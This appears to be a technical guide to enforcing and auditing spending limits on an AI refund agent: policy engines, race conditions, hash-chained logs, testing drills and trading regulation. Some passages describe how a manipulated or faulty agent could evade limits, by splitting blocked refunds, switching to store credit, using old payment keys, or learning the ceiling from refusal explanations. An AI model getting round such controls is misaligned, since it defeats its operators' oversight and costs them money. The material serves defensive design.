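| Field | The shop's entry | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Every refund agent, identified by its signed token | A new agent has no limit |
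| Action | Refunds and store credit | A planner refused a refund issues credit instead |
| Unit | US cents | One program reads 100 as dollars, another as cents |
| Limit | 200,000 | Each developer picks a number |
| Window | Any 60 minutes, by the ledger's clock | A clock-hour counter allows $4,000 in seconds |
| Scope | One total per agent, across all its sessions | Each new session starts a new total |
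| Response | Refuse and alert staff | The executor treats the refusal as an error and retries |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Nobody knows who may change it |
| Expiry | January 31, 2027 | A temporary number stays for years |

A rule's subject is whoever it applies to, and its scope is the set of actions that count towards one total. The ledger's clock matters because a caller with a wrong clock could move its own spending outside the window, so Peng's system takes the time from the service that holds the records.

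A quota should stay in force after its expiry date and trigger an alert to its owner, while an exception should end on its expiry date. If a quota stopped applying when it expired on January 31, the agents would have no limit on February 1.

Software can also write the policy. *AgentGuardian* (2026) derives limits from an agent's observed behaviour. For one research agent's file-reading tool, it produced patterns for the permitted file names and a daily window from 07:33 to 20:25, the earliest and latest times the tool had run. Such a limit can catch unusual activity, but because it reflects past use rather than a decision about what to allow, it would also block legitimate work at 20:26. If the agent misbehaved during the observation period, the policy might permit that misbehaviour.

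### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

General policy engines such as Open Policy Agent were built for questions like whether an employee may open a file. When Microsoft announced its Agent Control Specification in June 2026, it argued that these engines have no model of an agent's loop, so a developer still has to decide when to consult the engine, what information to send and how to carry out its decision. Every customer team had built its own version of this logic in prompts, application code or framework-specific hooks, and no security team could audit them all in one place.

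The specification fills the gap with a manifest, a file that connects rules to points in the loop. A manifest for the refund rule could be this short:

```yaml
agent_control_specification_version: "0.3.1-beta"
metadata:
  name: refund-agent
policies:
  refund_policy:
    type: rego
    query: data.shop.refunds.verdict
    bundle: ./policy
tools:
  issue_refund:
    id: issue_refund
    type: Tool
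intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy:
      id: refund_policy
    tool_name_from: $.tool_call.name
    policy_target: $.tool_call.args
```

The `policies` block names the Rego files and the result to read from them. The `intervention_points` block sets the engine to apply that policy before each tool call and specifies where to find the tool's name and arguments. Each intervention point can have only one policy, so the shop's Rego files also need rules for order lookups and emails, or the default would refuse those too.

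Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines eight such interception points.

| Interception point | When the host consults the engine | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before a session starts | Refuse to start an agent whose breaker is open |
| `input` | When a complaint arrives | Flag a suspected planted instruction |
| `pre_model_call` | Before a call to the model | Check the token budget |
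| `post_model_call` | After the model replies | Check the size of a proposed batch |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Apply the refund ceiling and quotas |
| `post_tool_call` | After a tool returns | Block another customer's record |
| `output` | Before the final reply leaves | Look for other customers' addresses |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | Look for unsettled reservations |

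The engine returns one of five verdicts. "Allow" lets the action proceed, and "warn" does the same but records a warning. "Deny" blocks the action. "Escalate" sends it for approval, and the host has to block it if no approval system is available. "Transform" replaces part of the action, for example by removing a tracking code from an email. The shop shouldn't use "transform" to cut a $380 refund to $100, because the customer would receive an amount that nobody had chosen.

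The engine is stateless, which means that it remembers nothing between calls. The host has to send a snapshot each time with everything the policy needs, including the ledger's total:

```json
{
  "tool_call": {
    "id": "r-1042",
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "args": {"order": "A17", "amount_cents": 3800}
  },
  "ledger": {"last_60m_cents": 190000}
}
```

Because the engine has no memory, it has no count to lose in a crash, and anyone can rerun a decision later from its snapshot. The engine is also deterministic, so the same manifest and snapshot produce the same verdict. However, a manifest can call classifiers or language models for evidence, and the guarantee holds only if they return the same evidence each time. A model that scores the same complaint differently on two days could change the verdict.

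Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* describes the engine as failing closed, meaning that it refuses an action if the manifest is malformed, the tool name is missing or the policy crashes. This protection doesn't cover a field that the host omits from the snapshot, because in Rego a condition that refers to a missing value fails to hold without raising an error. In the shop's file, a missing total makes the "allow" rule fail, so the engine refuses the refund. *Tutorial 55* instead allows by default and uses rules to deny. A quota written that way would stop working if the total were missing, and every refund up to the ceiling would pass.

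Cedar, Amazon's policy language, has a similar problem. It skips any rule it can't evaluate, so a rule forbidding refunds above the quota would have no effect if the total were missing from the request. Cedar can check rules in advance against a list of the fields each request must have, which catches the mistake if the shop keeps that list accurate.

Microsoft's specification has a working implementation that evaluates Rego and Cedar policies and has libraries for Python, Node.js, .NET and Rust. The June 2026 documentation lists it as version 0.3.1-beta, a public preview whose details may change before general release. Microsoft is adopting it as the policy layer of version 5.0 of its Agent Governance Toolkit.

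### When the total changes before the payment

A stateless engine can decide correctly on every snapshot and still let agents overspend. Suppose the ledger shows $1,900 for the past hour and two $100 refunds arrive together. The host builds a snapshot for each, and both snapshots show $1,900. The engine allows both refunds, because each alone would bring the total to exactly the $2,000 limit. The shop pays both, and the total reaches $2,100. If a planner put 30 refund calls in one reply and the host built all the snapshots before the first payment, the total could reach $4,900.

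Peng calls this stale authorization because the engine's decision was right when it was made but was no longer right when the money moved. Ordinary database safeguards may not catch it, because the two payments change different customers' accounts and conflict only through the shared budget.

In one of Peng's tests, 256 transfers competed for a budget that covered 50. An application read the total, passed it to Cedar and then made the transfer if Cedar allowed it. On average, 80.8 transfers went through. A plain check in code with the same gap between reading the total and making the transfer let through 79.4, so the fault wasn't in Cedar's rules. Three other methods each let through exactly 50: a single lock around every transfer, a check written into a database transaction, and Peng's prototype, MasuGate.

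The remedy is to reserve the money in the ledger as part of the decision:

```
on a proposed refund of amount a:
    lock this agent's refund budget
        total = spent + reserved in the last 60 minutes
        verdict = engine(snapshot containing total and a)
        if verdict is allow: record a reservation of a
    unlock
    if verdict is allow: call the provider, then settle
```

The second refund now waits until the first has its reservation, so its snapshot shows $2,000 and the engine refuses it. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, works the same way. It checks the daily, weekly and monthly budgets and reserves the amount in all of them before processing any other request.

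Each lock should cover one budget rather than the whole system. Peng ran 32 clients that shared 16 budgets, with ten milliseconds of work inside each lock. A single global lock handled 52.7 transfers a second, while MasuGate, which locks only the budgets involved, handled 86.4. Without the added work, the global lock was slightly faster. This difference doesn't matter to a shop with one refund every two minutes, but slow checks do. If a language model takes three seconds to score a complaint, the host should finish the scoring before it takes the lock.

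Human approval lengthens the same gap from milliseconds to hours. A manager might approve a $90 refund while $100 remains in the quota, and other refunds might use up the $100 before the payment goes out. The host can check again before paying, though it may then refuse a refund the manager has approved, or it can reserve the $90 while the manager decides. Peng compared the two methods in a test where other work always competed for the same budget. Checking again invalidated every approval, while reserving preserved them all. Other customers can't use the reserved $90 during the wait, so the reservation should lapse if the manager doesn't answer.

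Peng also tested an earlier version of Microsoft's toolkit, 4.1.0, on a scripted purchasing process without a language model. The toolkit's own cost counter checks and charges in one step, and it never exceeded a daily cost limit. The counter did not cover team budgets or stock levels, which the test passed to the policy engine as ordinary context. On average, 71.6 purchases went through, and 12.6 of them relied on outdated figures. MasuGate completed an average of 70.6, all valid. A product may therefore count some things safely and others not, so the shop should check whether its refunds are counted safely.

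The gateway in Amazon's agent policy service keeps each session's history and checks it against rules written in an extended form of Cedar, so the host doesn't have to pass in a total. A quota for the whole shop still needs a ledger that persists across sessions.

### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard, which OWASP took over, is a separate project from Microsoft's specification, although both are abbreviated ACS and cover some of the same ground. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates the standard's first public version, 0.1.0, to May 27, 2026. Fogel works for a security vendor that helped found the standard's project.

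The Agent Control Standard defines hooks, which are points where the host must pause and consult a separate program called a Guardian Agent. One hook is particularly relevant to ASI08. According to the launch announcement, it fires when an agent "transitions from planning to execution", which is where the OWASP guideline recommends limits. Microsoft's eight points include no direct equivalent. The nearest are the checks after the model replies and before each tool call.

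A check on the whole plan can catch problems before any calls run, while a check on single calls may catch them only after some have gone through. If the planner that misread the delivery list proposes 40 refunds of $100, the plan comes to $4,000, and a rule can refuse it before the first payment. A check before each call would let 20 refunds go out before the hourly quota stopped the rest. But the plan check can't replace the other checks, because agents revise their plans after each result, and a faulty executor may not follow the plan it receives.

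| | Microsoft's specification | OWASP's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A policy engine, from rules in a manifest | A Guardian Agent, called through hooks |
| Where | Eight points, all around the input, model, tools and output | Also at the start of execution, memory writes and new sub-agents |
| Verdicts | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform | Allow, deny, modify; Fogel adds ask and defer |
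| Other contents | Labels for sensitive data | Formats for activity records and for a live list of an agent's components |
| Version in mid-2026 | 0.3.1-beta | 0.1.0 |

The Agent Control Standard has a small mandatory core and optional parts, so a product could support it without supporting the hook the shop needs. It is also unclear how much of the standard works yet. The launch announcement mentions reference implementations, but the roadmap in a copy of the project's README limits version 0.1 to documentation and data formats, puts a sample Guardian Agent in version 1, and leaves an agent that supports "deny" and "modify" until version 3. That copy may be out of date, but a buyer should still ask a vendor to show its product denying an action.

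The two could work together, with a Guardian Agent consulting Microsoft's engine. If the shop wants to run something now, it would be better off with Microsoft's specification. It could write its rules in Rego or Cedar so that it can keep them if the standard changes.

### Conflicting limits and exceptions

Once rules are in files, several can apply to the same refund. The company might cap refunds at $100, and a team might write its own file with a cap of $500. The safest convention is that the tighter limit wins, so a lower level can reduce a limit but not raise it:

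effective ceiling = min(company ceiling, team ceiling, task ceiling)

Permissions combine in a similar way: an action must be allowed at every level. In *ActGov* (2026), an action must fall within the current task's permissions and break no security rule. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents, evaluates some safety checks before any ordinary rule, because a broad "allow" shouldn't override a restriction written for one task.

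Which of two limits is tighter can depend on the speed of an attack. A quota of $2,000 an hour stops a sudden attack sooner than a quota of $15,000 a day, but a slow attack can stay under the hourly quota and still reach the daily one. The system should keep both and refuse any refund that breaks either. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company's gateway to language models that likewise blocks a request as soon as any limit is reached.

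*AESP* does the opposite and approves an action if any one of an agent's policies permits it. This makes temporary arrangements simple, because a shop could add a $500 emergency policy for a busy weekend without changing the $100 one. But if someone forgets to remove the emergency policy, the real ceiling stays at $500 even though the $100 rule is still in the file.

In Microsoft's specification, a manifest can inherit from parent manifests through a field called `extends`. The toolkit merges them before the engine evaluates anything, so the engine receives a single manifest and can't identify which level a rule came from. The merging rules therefore determine whether a team can loosen the company's limit, and the company should test the merged manifest rather than the separate files.

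Cedar has the convention built in. Each rule either permits or forbids, and one matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules, regardless of order. If a company writes its ceiling as a "forbid" rule, a team's "permit" rule can't override it. *Tether*, the monitor for command-line agents, has machine-checked proofs of similar properties for its own policy language, including that a policy marked as required can't be bypassed and that the order of policies makes no difference.

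A strict "forbid" makes exceptions harder, and that is mostly a good thing. Suppose a customer is owed $300 for a broken lamp. Adding a "permit" has no effect, so the exception has to go into the rule itself:

```cedar
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"issue_refund",
    resource
)
when { context.amount_cents > 10000 }
unless { context.approved_for_this_refund };
```

The host sets the last field from its record of approvals, which the planner can't write to. Each approval should name the order, the amount, the approver and an expiry time, and be valid for only one use. Raising the ceiling to $300 for an afternoon would also pay the customer, but it would triple what a manipulated agent could take with each refund.

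### Changing the rules while agents run

An organization that tightens a quota partway through the day has to decide whether money already spent counts against the new limit. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* counts it. The gateway stores spending by user, model and period, separately from the rules, and works out which rules apply at each request. A new monthly cap therefore includes what was spent earlier that month, before the cap existed.

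If the shop cut its daily quota from $15,000 to $10,000 when it had already paid out $11,000, refunds would stop at once. The shop probably wants that after an incident, but it would be an unpleasant surprise during a routine change. Amazon's gateway has the opposite problem, because its session counts restart whenever the rules change. An agent that had used $450 of a $500 session quota could spend another $400 after the shop lowered the quota to $400, for a total of $850.

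Applying a new rule to old spending requires detailed enough records. A system can't apply a new limit per customer to past refunds if its ledger keeps only an hourly total for each agent, or a new daily quota if it deletes entries after 60 minutes. It makes sense to store each refund with its agent, customer, tool and time, and to keep the entries for longer than the longest window anyone is likely to want.

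The policy also needs a rule for decisions in progress when a limit changes. If a manager is still considering a $90 refund when the ceiling drops to $50, the host should apply the new ceiling before it pays. If the ceiling rises instead, a refund that the engine refused earlier shouldn't go through automatically, because the customer may have received the money another way. The agent can propose it again. Neither change affects refunds already sent to the payment provider.

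A policy file can break things as fast as code can. Google's quota outage, for example, began with a policy change that contained blank fields. The shop can reject a file with missing fields before any engine loads it, and can try a looser limit on one agent before applying it to the rest. An urgent cut to a limit can't wait for a one-agent trial. Some agents will still have the old limit until all five hosts have loaded the new file, so in an emergency it is safer to trip the breaker, change the file and restart.

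### What formal analysis can and can't prove

Cedar's designers left out loops and other features so that a tool could check every possible input, not just those a tester thought of. The tool translates the rules into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that either finds a request matching the formulas or proves that none exists.

Suppose the shop lowers the ceiling from $500 to $100. It can use the solver to check whether the new policy allows any request that the old one refused. If a developer has typed 100000 cents instead of 10000, the real ceiling is $1,000, and the solver would return an example such as a $600 refund. A few sample tests at $38 and $5,000 would miss the mistake. The same method can find a rule that never applies, or prove that a tidied-up policy file gives the same answers as the original.

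The proof covers only the rules. It can't show that the ledger's total is correct, that the gateway enforces the decision, or that a tool with "lookup" in its name doesn't also make payments. It treats each request separately, so it also can't show that two requests together stay within the budget. In Peng's Cedar test, the rule was correct and would have passed analysis, but the system still made about 30 transfers too many.

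The proofs also cover a model of the language rather than the program that runs. *Tether* notes that Cedar has a formal model in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and a separate, faster engine. Cedar's developers run both on the same inputs and compare the answers, which gives good evidence that the two match but does not prove it.

### Rules about the order of actions

The refund rules so far check a single call and a total. Other limits depend on earlier steps, such as a rule that the agent must look up an order before refunding it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) groups the research languages Progent and AgentSpec with systems that control each call's privileges or constrain a sequence of calls. Its own system, FORGE, can trace information back through any number of steps, including from one agent to another. A rule could then refuse a refund whose amount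 originally came from an untrusted email.

*Sapien* (2026) describes the permitted sequences directly, using an extended form of regular expressions, the notation programmers use to search for patterns in text. For the shop, the pattern would be an order lookup, then a refund for that order of no more than the recorded price, then an email. The engine allows a call only if the history so far could still become a permitted sequence. If a designer forgot a legitimate order of steps, the engine would block it. Sapien can leave parts of a pattern open until later. It can also use a language model to check conditions written in plain English, but those checks lack the certainty of the rest.

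*LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a checker that tests calls against rules that can refer to the past, and proves that it follows the rules' formal meaning. In tests on customer-service tasks with five small and medium-sized models, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the checker and none with it. That result is close to guaranteed, because the checker enforces the same policy that defines which calls are forbidden. More usefully, adding the checker didn't significantly change task success when it explained each refusal. Four of the five models had higher task success with explanations than with bare refusals.

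In a separate test of direct prompt injection, the share of successful attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The remaining attacks presumably needed only calls that the policy allows. Explanations also have a drawback for the shop, because a manipulated planner can learn from them where the ceiling is.

*Tether* keeps labels on files instead of a list of events. If an agent copies a confidential file into a harmless report, the label spreads to the report. The monitor allows the agent to upload the report before the copy but refuses the same command afterwards. According to *Tether*, monitors that only record events, including Amazon's, need rules that trace such copies themselves, over a fixed number of steps. An agent could get around such a rule by making one more copy.

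*Tether* blocked every attack it could model in two sets of coding tasks, and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. It used the same policy for every task, apart from the initial labels, which is encouraging for anyone maintaining such a file. The figures exclude runs that involved databases or background programs, and attacks that break no rule about the flow of data. This kind of policy language wouldn't help with a refund for a mug that never broke, because that attack breaks no such rule.

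### When ordinary code is enough

The if-statement at the start of this comparison has advantages. It is six lines long, and any developer can write a test for it. It needs no engine, manifest or second language, so there can be no mismatch between the fields the host sends and the fields the rule expects. If the ledger total is missing, Python raises an error that stops the refund, whereas some Rego files would stop enforcing the quota.

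Delay is a weaker argument against writing limits as policy. *NOMOS* reports decisions within microseconds for its compiled rules, which is negligible next to a payment that takes half a second. Running the policy engine on another machine adds a network trip, which can matter for an agent that makes thousands of calls a minute. It also adds another service that can be down when a customer wants a refund.

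Peng's results support the case for code. The hand-written transaction was exactly as correct as MasuGate, and slightly faster when each transfer took ten milliseconds. It prevented overspending by keeping the check and the reservation together. The six-line version above reads the total and pays in separate steps, which the shop would have to fix whether it wrote the limit as code or as policy.

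The drawbacks of keeping limits in code appear as a company grows. If a second team builds an agent in another language, someone has to copy the limits, and the copies diverge. If an auditor asks for every spending limit in force on a certain date, the company has to reconstruct the answer from old releases. As a rough rule, a company with one agent and three limits should write a well-tested function, and one with a dozen agents on several frameworks should write policy files.

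The shop could also keep the checks in code and move only the numbers, owners and expiry dates into a small versioned file. The head of customer service could then change a quota without changing the executor's code, and the file would hold most of what a policy engine would need later.

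## Testing and auditing the limits

A versioned policy file shows which limits the shop meant to have, but not whether the gateway had loaded the file on a particular afternoon or whether every refund went through the gateway. If a customer complains that the agent refused her $38 refund for a broken mug, an auditor will mostly need evidence that the shop could only have collected at the time of the refusal.

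### What an auditor asks

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Which limits applied at that moment? | The policy version in the decision record, and an archive of every version |
| Who approved them? | A change record with the author, the approver, the date and the change itself |
| Did the check cover every path to the tool? | A list of all credentials that can pay refunds, and a comparison of the provider's records with the gateway's |
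| Did the limit act? | The verdict, the gateway's mode, and no matching payment at the provider |
| Can someone reproduce the decision? | The inputs, the policy and the engine version, which together give the same verdict again |

The gateway that made the decision should write the policy version into the record. The date of a change isn't enough to identify the version, because one gateway may load a new file minutes before another. If the shop merges several files into one policy, it should archive the merged result.

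Coverage is the hardest to prove because a payment that bypassed the gateway does not appear in the gateway's log, so the auditor has to start from the payment provider's records. On a normal day, these list 300 refunds, 285 from the agent and 15 that staff handled because they were above the $100 ceiling. If the records list 303 refunds and three match neither the gateway's log nor the staff's, there is another way to issue refunds. The comparison works only if the agent and the staff use separate credentials.

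A verdict of "deny" doesn't prove that the gateway blocked the payment, because it may have been in log-only mode. The auditor has to confirm with the provider that no money moved.

### The record of one refusal

A complete record of the customer's refusal could look like this:

```json
{
  "record_number": 48213,
  "time": "2026-10-06T14:32:07.418Z",
  "gateway": "gateway-1",
  "agent": "refund-agent",
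  "run": "c-7731",
  "action_id": "r-1088",
  "action": "issue_refund",
  "requested_cents": 3800,
  "counter": "last_60m_cents",
  "counter_before": 196500,
  "limit": 200000,
  "policy_version": "refunds-14",
  "policy_hash": "7be1c04d",
  "engine_version": "0.3.1-beta",
  "mode": "enforce",
  "verdict": "deny",
  "reason": "hourly_quota_reached",
  "snapshot_hash": "c95a20f7",
  "previous_hash": "1d88e3b2",
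  "hash": "a40f6c19"
}
```

The agent had already paid out or reserved $1,965 in the past hour. Another $38 would have brought the total to $2,003, so the gateway refused it. The shop can tell the customer that she did nothing wrong.

The log has to record the counter value the engine used while it held the lock on the budget. If the gateway looked up the total again to write the log, another refund might have changed it. The logged reason also needs to identify the limit that caused the refusal. The Rego file shown earlier returns "no_rule_allows_this" for every refusal, so an auditor couldn't tell a full quota from a refund above the ceiling.

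The gateway should save the same record for allowed refunds before the executor calls the provider. Otherwise, a crash after the call could leave a payment with no record of the decision to allow it.

### Hash chains

Someone who wanted to hide a bad refund could edit its record. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. The gateway computes each record's hash, using a function such as SHA-256, from the record's contents and the hash of the record before it:

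hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

(The SHA-256 hashes in the example are shortened from 64 characters.) If someone changes the amount in record 48,213, the record's hash no longer matches its contents. If they also recompute that hash, it no longer matches the copy stored in record 48,214, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who can rewrite the whole log can change a record and recompute every later hash, which leaves a valid chain. They could also delete the last ten records, and the rest would still be consistent. The shop can make both detectable by sending the latest hash and record number every hour to someone outside the team, such as its accountant. An intruder could then go undetected only by altering records written since the last message.

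Even a perfect chain shows only that nobody changed the records after they were written. If a faulty ledger reported $1,965 when the true total was $1,500, the chain preserves the wrong number. If an agent used an old payment key to bypass the gateway, the chain looks complete but has no record of the refund. Only the comparison with the provider's records would reveal that refund.

### Reproducing a decision without keeping everything

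To reproduce a decision exactly, an auditor needs the whole snapshot that the engine received. For the shop, that could include the customer's name, address and complaint. Copying it into a log that many employees can read would create a privacy risk.

The engine in Microsoft's Agent Control Specification sends event data, or telemetry, to monitoring tools. According to Microsoft, this telemetry by default contains no raw prompts, tool arguments, model output, secrets or personal data. The Agent Governance Toolkit documentation lists what it does contain, including the decision, the reason code, the policy's ID, the action's identity and how long the evaluation took.

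With those defaults, an auditor can see that the refund policy refused action r-1088 but can't rerun the decision, because the amount was a tool argument. A policy can attach an evidence object to its verdict, and the engine passes it on to the telemetry. The shop could record the requested amount and the counter value there, which is enough to check the quota's arithmetic. The run ID still links these numbers to a customer, so the shop should restrict access to them too.

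Other rules depend on more than numbers. If a classifier scored the complaint as suspicious, the shop must keep the score, since rerunning the classifier could give a different one. The auditor can then check that the policy handled the score correctly, but needs the complaint's text to judge whether the score made sense.

A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the full snapshots, store them separately for a limited time and put only their hashes in the log. The shop can then delete a customer's snapshot without breaking the chain, although nobody can fully rerun that decision afterwards. An ordinary hash doesn't hide a value that people can guess. If order numbers ran from A1 to A99999, anyone could hash them all and find the match within seconds. The shop should therefore use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without the secret key.

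### From single rules to a misbehaving planner

The cheapest tests are unit tests, which send made-up requests to the policy engine and compare the verdicts with the expected ones. For the refund file, they might begin like this:

```rego
package shop.refunds_test
import rego.v1
import data.shop.refunds

request(amount, total) := {
    "tool": {"name": "issue_refund"},
    "policy_target": {"value": {"amount_cents": amount}},
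    "snapshot": {"ledger": {"last_60m_cents": total}}
}

test_exactly_at_ceiling if {
    refunds.verdict.decision == "allow" with input as request(10000, 0)
}

test_one_cent_over_ceiling if {
    refunds.verdict.decision == "deny" with input as request(10001, 0)
}

test_negative_amount if {
    refunds.verdict.decision == "deny" with input as request(-50000, 0)
}
```

The shop should also test requests with a missing total, an unknown tool and a total one cent below the quota. It can check the tests by breaking the policy on purpose. If it changes `<=` to `<` and every test still passes, the tests don't cover the boundary.

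The next tests cover the ledger, which unit tests leave out because they supply the total themselves. To test the sliding window, a tester could pay out $2,000 at 10:59:58 and request another dollar at 11:00:02. The gateway should refuse that request, then allow the same one at 11:59:59. To test parallel calls, the tester could set the total to $1,900, send 30 refunds of $100 at once to a fake payment provider, and check that exactly one goes through.

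One successful run is weak evidence that the limit works, because overspending depends on timing. If overspending occurs in 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Adding a short delay between reading the total and reserving the money makes overspending much more likely to appear in faulty code, while correct code still passes.

Once the shop has installed the circuit breakers, a tester can trip them deliberately to check that they work. The tester makes the fake provider return five errors, then checks that the sixth call never leaves the gateway, that an alert reaches a person, and that the breaker resets only as intended. The tester should also stop the policy engine, then the ledger, and confirm that the gateway refuses refunds each time.

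The live system needs a test too, because its settings can differ from the copy's. Once a day, the shop could request a $100.01 refund on an order of its own, which the gateway should refuse. If someone has left the ceiling in log-only mode, the refund will go through to the shop's own card and reveal the mistake.

A drill runs a planner designed to do as much damage as it can. The planner should be a script rather than a language model, because a model might not misbehave, and the drill would then test the model instead of the limits. The script should request the largest refunds at full speed, split large refunds into small ones, open new sessions, switch to store credit, create sub-agents and try to contact the provider directly. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's summary, lists testing multi-step plans before deployment as a measure against cascading failures.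 For the shop, one such plan might be 40 order lookups followed by 40 refunds.

The drill measures a loss to compare with the calculated one. If the limits should hold the loss to $2,000 but the script gets $2,600 out of the fake provider, a path or a counter is missing. The drill also measures how long staff take to react. If they take 22 minutes instead of 15, the token bucket alone would allow 42 refunds instead of 35, or $4,200 instead of $3,500.

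The shop has to repeat these tests when something changes. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) lists changes after which a trading firm should consider retesting its algorithms, including new thresholds, different alert triggers, a replaced data feed and a retrained model. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. A model update from the shop's vendor is a good reason to repeat the drill, even if the policy hasn't changed.

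### Replaying recorded traffic

Drills show how much a limit lets through, but not how often it would obstruct honest customers. A replay test estimates this by applying a policy to recorded actions. CapFence Labs' *Replay engine model* uses a recorded $5,000 transfer as an example. The old policy sent transfers above $1,000 for approval, and the new one refuses those above $2,500, so the replay reports that the decision has changed from requiring approval to refusal.

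Suppose the shop replays 100 normal days against five possible hourly quotas. The figures below are invented. A day counts as interrupted if the quota would have refused at least one legitimate refund. The last column gives the most a runaway executor could pay out before staff react, assuming the spending breaker fails.

| Hourly quota | Normal days interrupted, out of 100 | Largest loss in 15 minutes |
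|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 41 | $1,500 |
| $2,000 | 6 | $2,000 |
| $2,500 | 2 | $2,500 |
| $3,000 | 1 | $3,000 |
| $4,000 | 0 | $3,500 |

The last loss is $3,500 because the token bucket stops the executor before it reaches the quota. Raising the quota from $1,500 to $2,000 avoids 35 interrupted days and adds $500 to the possible loss. Raising it again to $3,000 avoids only five more days and adds another $1,000. If an interrupted day costs the shop $50 in staff time, those five days cost $250. The $3,000 quota is then worthwhile only if the shop expects a runaway executor less than once in 400 days, and few shops could be that confident about a new agent.

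The zero in the last row doesn't rule out days when spending would exceed $4,000 in an hour. If such a day came once every 34 days on average, 100 recorded days would still include none about 5% of the time. Shorter recordings are much more likely to miss interruptions. If a quota interrupts work on 6% of days, a one-week replay has a 65% chance of finding no interruptions. SafeClaw's *Simulation Before Enforcement Pattern* also notes that rare kinds of action may never appear while a team is observing its agent.

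OWASP's guidelines on cascading failures advise replaying recorded actions before loosening a policy. This is sensible because a looser rule can allow actions that the old one refused, and the replay shows which ones. Suppose the shop wants to raise its ceiling from $100 to $150, and 600 of the 1,500 larger refunds that staff handled over the 100 days fall below the new ceiling. If staff had rejected 12 of those 600, the agent might have paid those 12, costing the shop up to $1,800. The shop can weigh that loss against having staff review six fewer refunds a day.

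A replay that tests a looser quota has to include the requests the old quota refused. If the shop replays only completed refunds from a period with a $2,000 quota, no hour exceeds $2,000, so every looser quota appears to interrupt nobody. The replay also has to preserve the original order and timing of requests, and exclude from the running total any refund the new policy would have refused.

### When the blocked agent does something else

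The recorded actions all follow from what happened under the old policy. CapFence Labs notes that a replay doesn't run the model again, so it can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

Suppose the log contains a $380 refund followed by an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. A replay with the $100 ceiling would refuse the refund and count $380 as saved. It would still allow the email, which a real agent would probably not have sent after a refusal. The planner might also have responded to the refusal by proposing four refunds of $95, each under the ceiling. ESMA likewise advises firms to make sure that human traders can't get around a limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

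A replay can also overstate a limit's effects. If a planner that was refused a refund proposed it five times in the original recording, the replay may count five dissatisfied customers instead of one. The first refusal might also have led the planner to hand the case to staff, and then the rest of the recorded session would not have happened.

Replay is therefore most reliable up to the first changed verdict in a session. After that, the shop can run the real model against a simulated order system and payment provider, starting from the recorded conversation. This takes longer and uses model tokens. Each session also needs several runs because the model may behave differently each time. The shop could save money by doing this only for sessions in which the replay changed a verdict. For the $2,000 quota, those sessions would fall on six of the 100 days.

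### How trading law made limits auditable

Stock markets had fast, automated executors long before language models existed, and regulators turned many of these practices into law. In the US, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the market access rule, 15c3-5, which Knight Capital later broke.

Besides limits, the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over the financial risk controls, so a customer who trades through it can't adjust them. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, describes periodic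 testing of the controls as the basis for that certificate.

The EU's rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, covers firms that trade by algorithm, and one of its provisions is close to what an agent's executor needs. Firms must count how many times a trading strategy has been applied automatically and, after a preset number of repeats, disable the system until a designated employee switches it back on. This combines a repetition quota with a circuit breaker's manual reset. It doesn't depend on errors or losses, so it would suit a fault like Knight's.

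Other provisions answer the auditor's questions directly.

| Question | What RTS 6 requires |
|---|---|
| Which limits applied? | Preset limits on the price, value and number of orders before an algorithm goes live |
| Who approved them? | A record of each material software change: when, by whom, approved by whom, and what changed |
| Did the check cover every path? | Comparison of the firm's own logs with records from exchanges and brokers |
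| Did the limit act? | Yearly tests at twice the highest volume of the past six months, and alerts within five seconds |
| Can someone reproduce events? | A surveillance system that can replay orders and transactions afterwards |

RTS 6 also requires a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders. To cancel only some of them, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. A firm can send an order that its limits have blocked only if its risk managers check it and a designated person authorises it. The exception is temporary and covers one specific trade, like a single-use approval to buy a $300 lamp.

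These rules don't guarantee good limits, because neither sets a dollar amount. A firm could document, test and certify a ceiling that is far too high. After a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls in 2024. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that practices differed and weren't always robust. ESMA's non-binding briefing now says that traders shouldn't be able to override a hard limit on their own. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary, adds that firms should collect statistics on how often each control triggers. The shop could do the same, because a limit that never triggers may be too loose or may not be connected to anything.

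### The EU AI Act and NIST

The EU's AI Act applies similar ideas to high-risk AI systems, but in much more general terms. Under Article 12, these systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A blog post, *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), groups the events into three kinds: those that help identify risks or substantial modifications, those needed to monitor the product after its sale, and those needed to monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require the logs to be kept for at least six months. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

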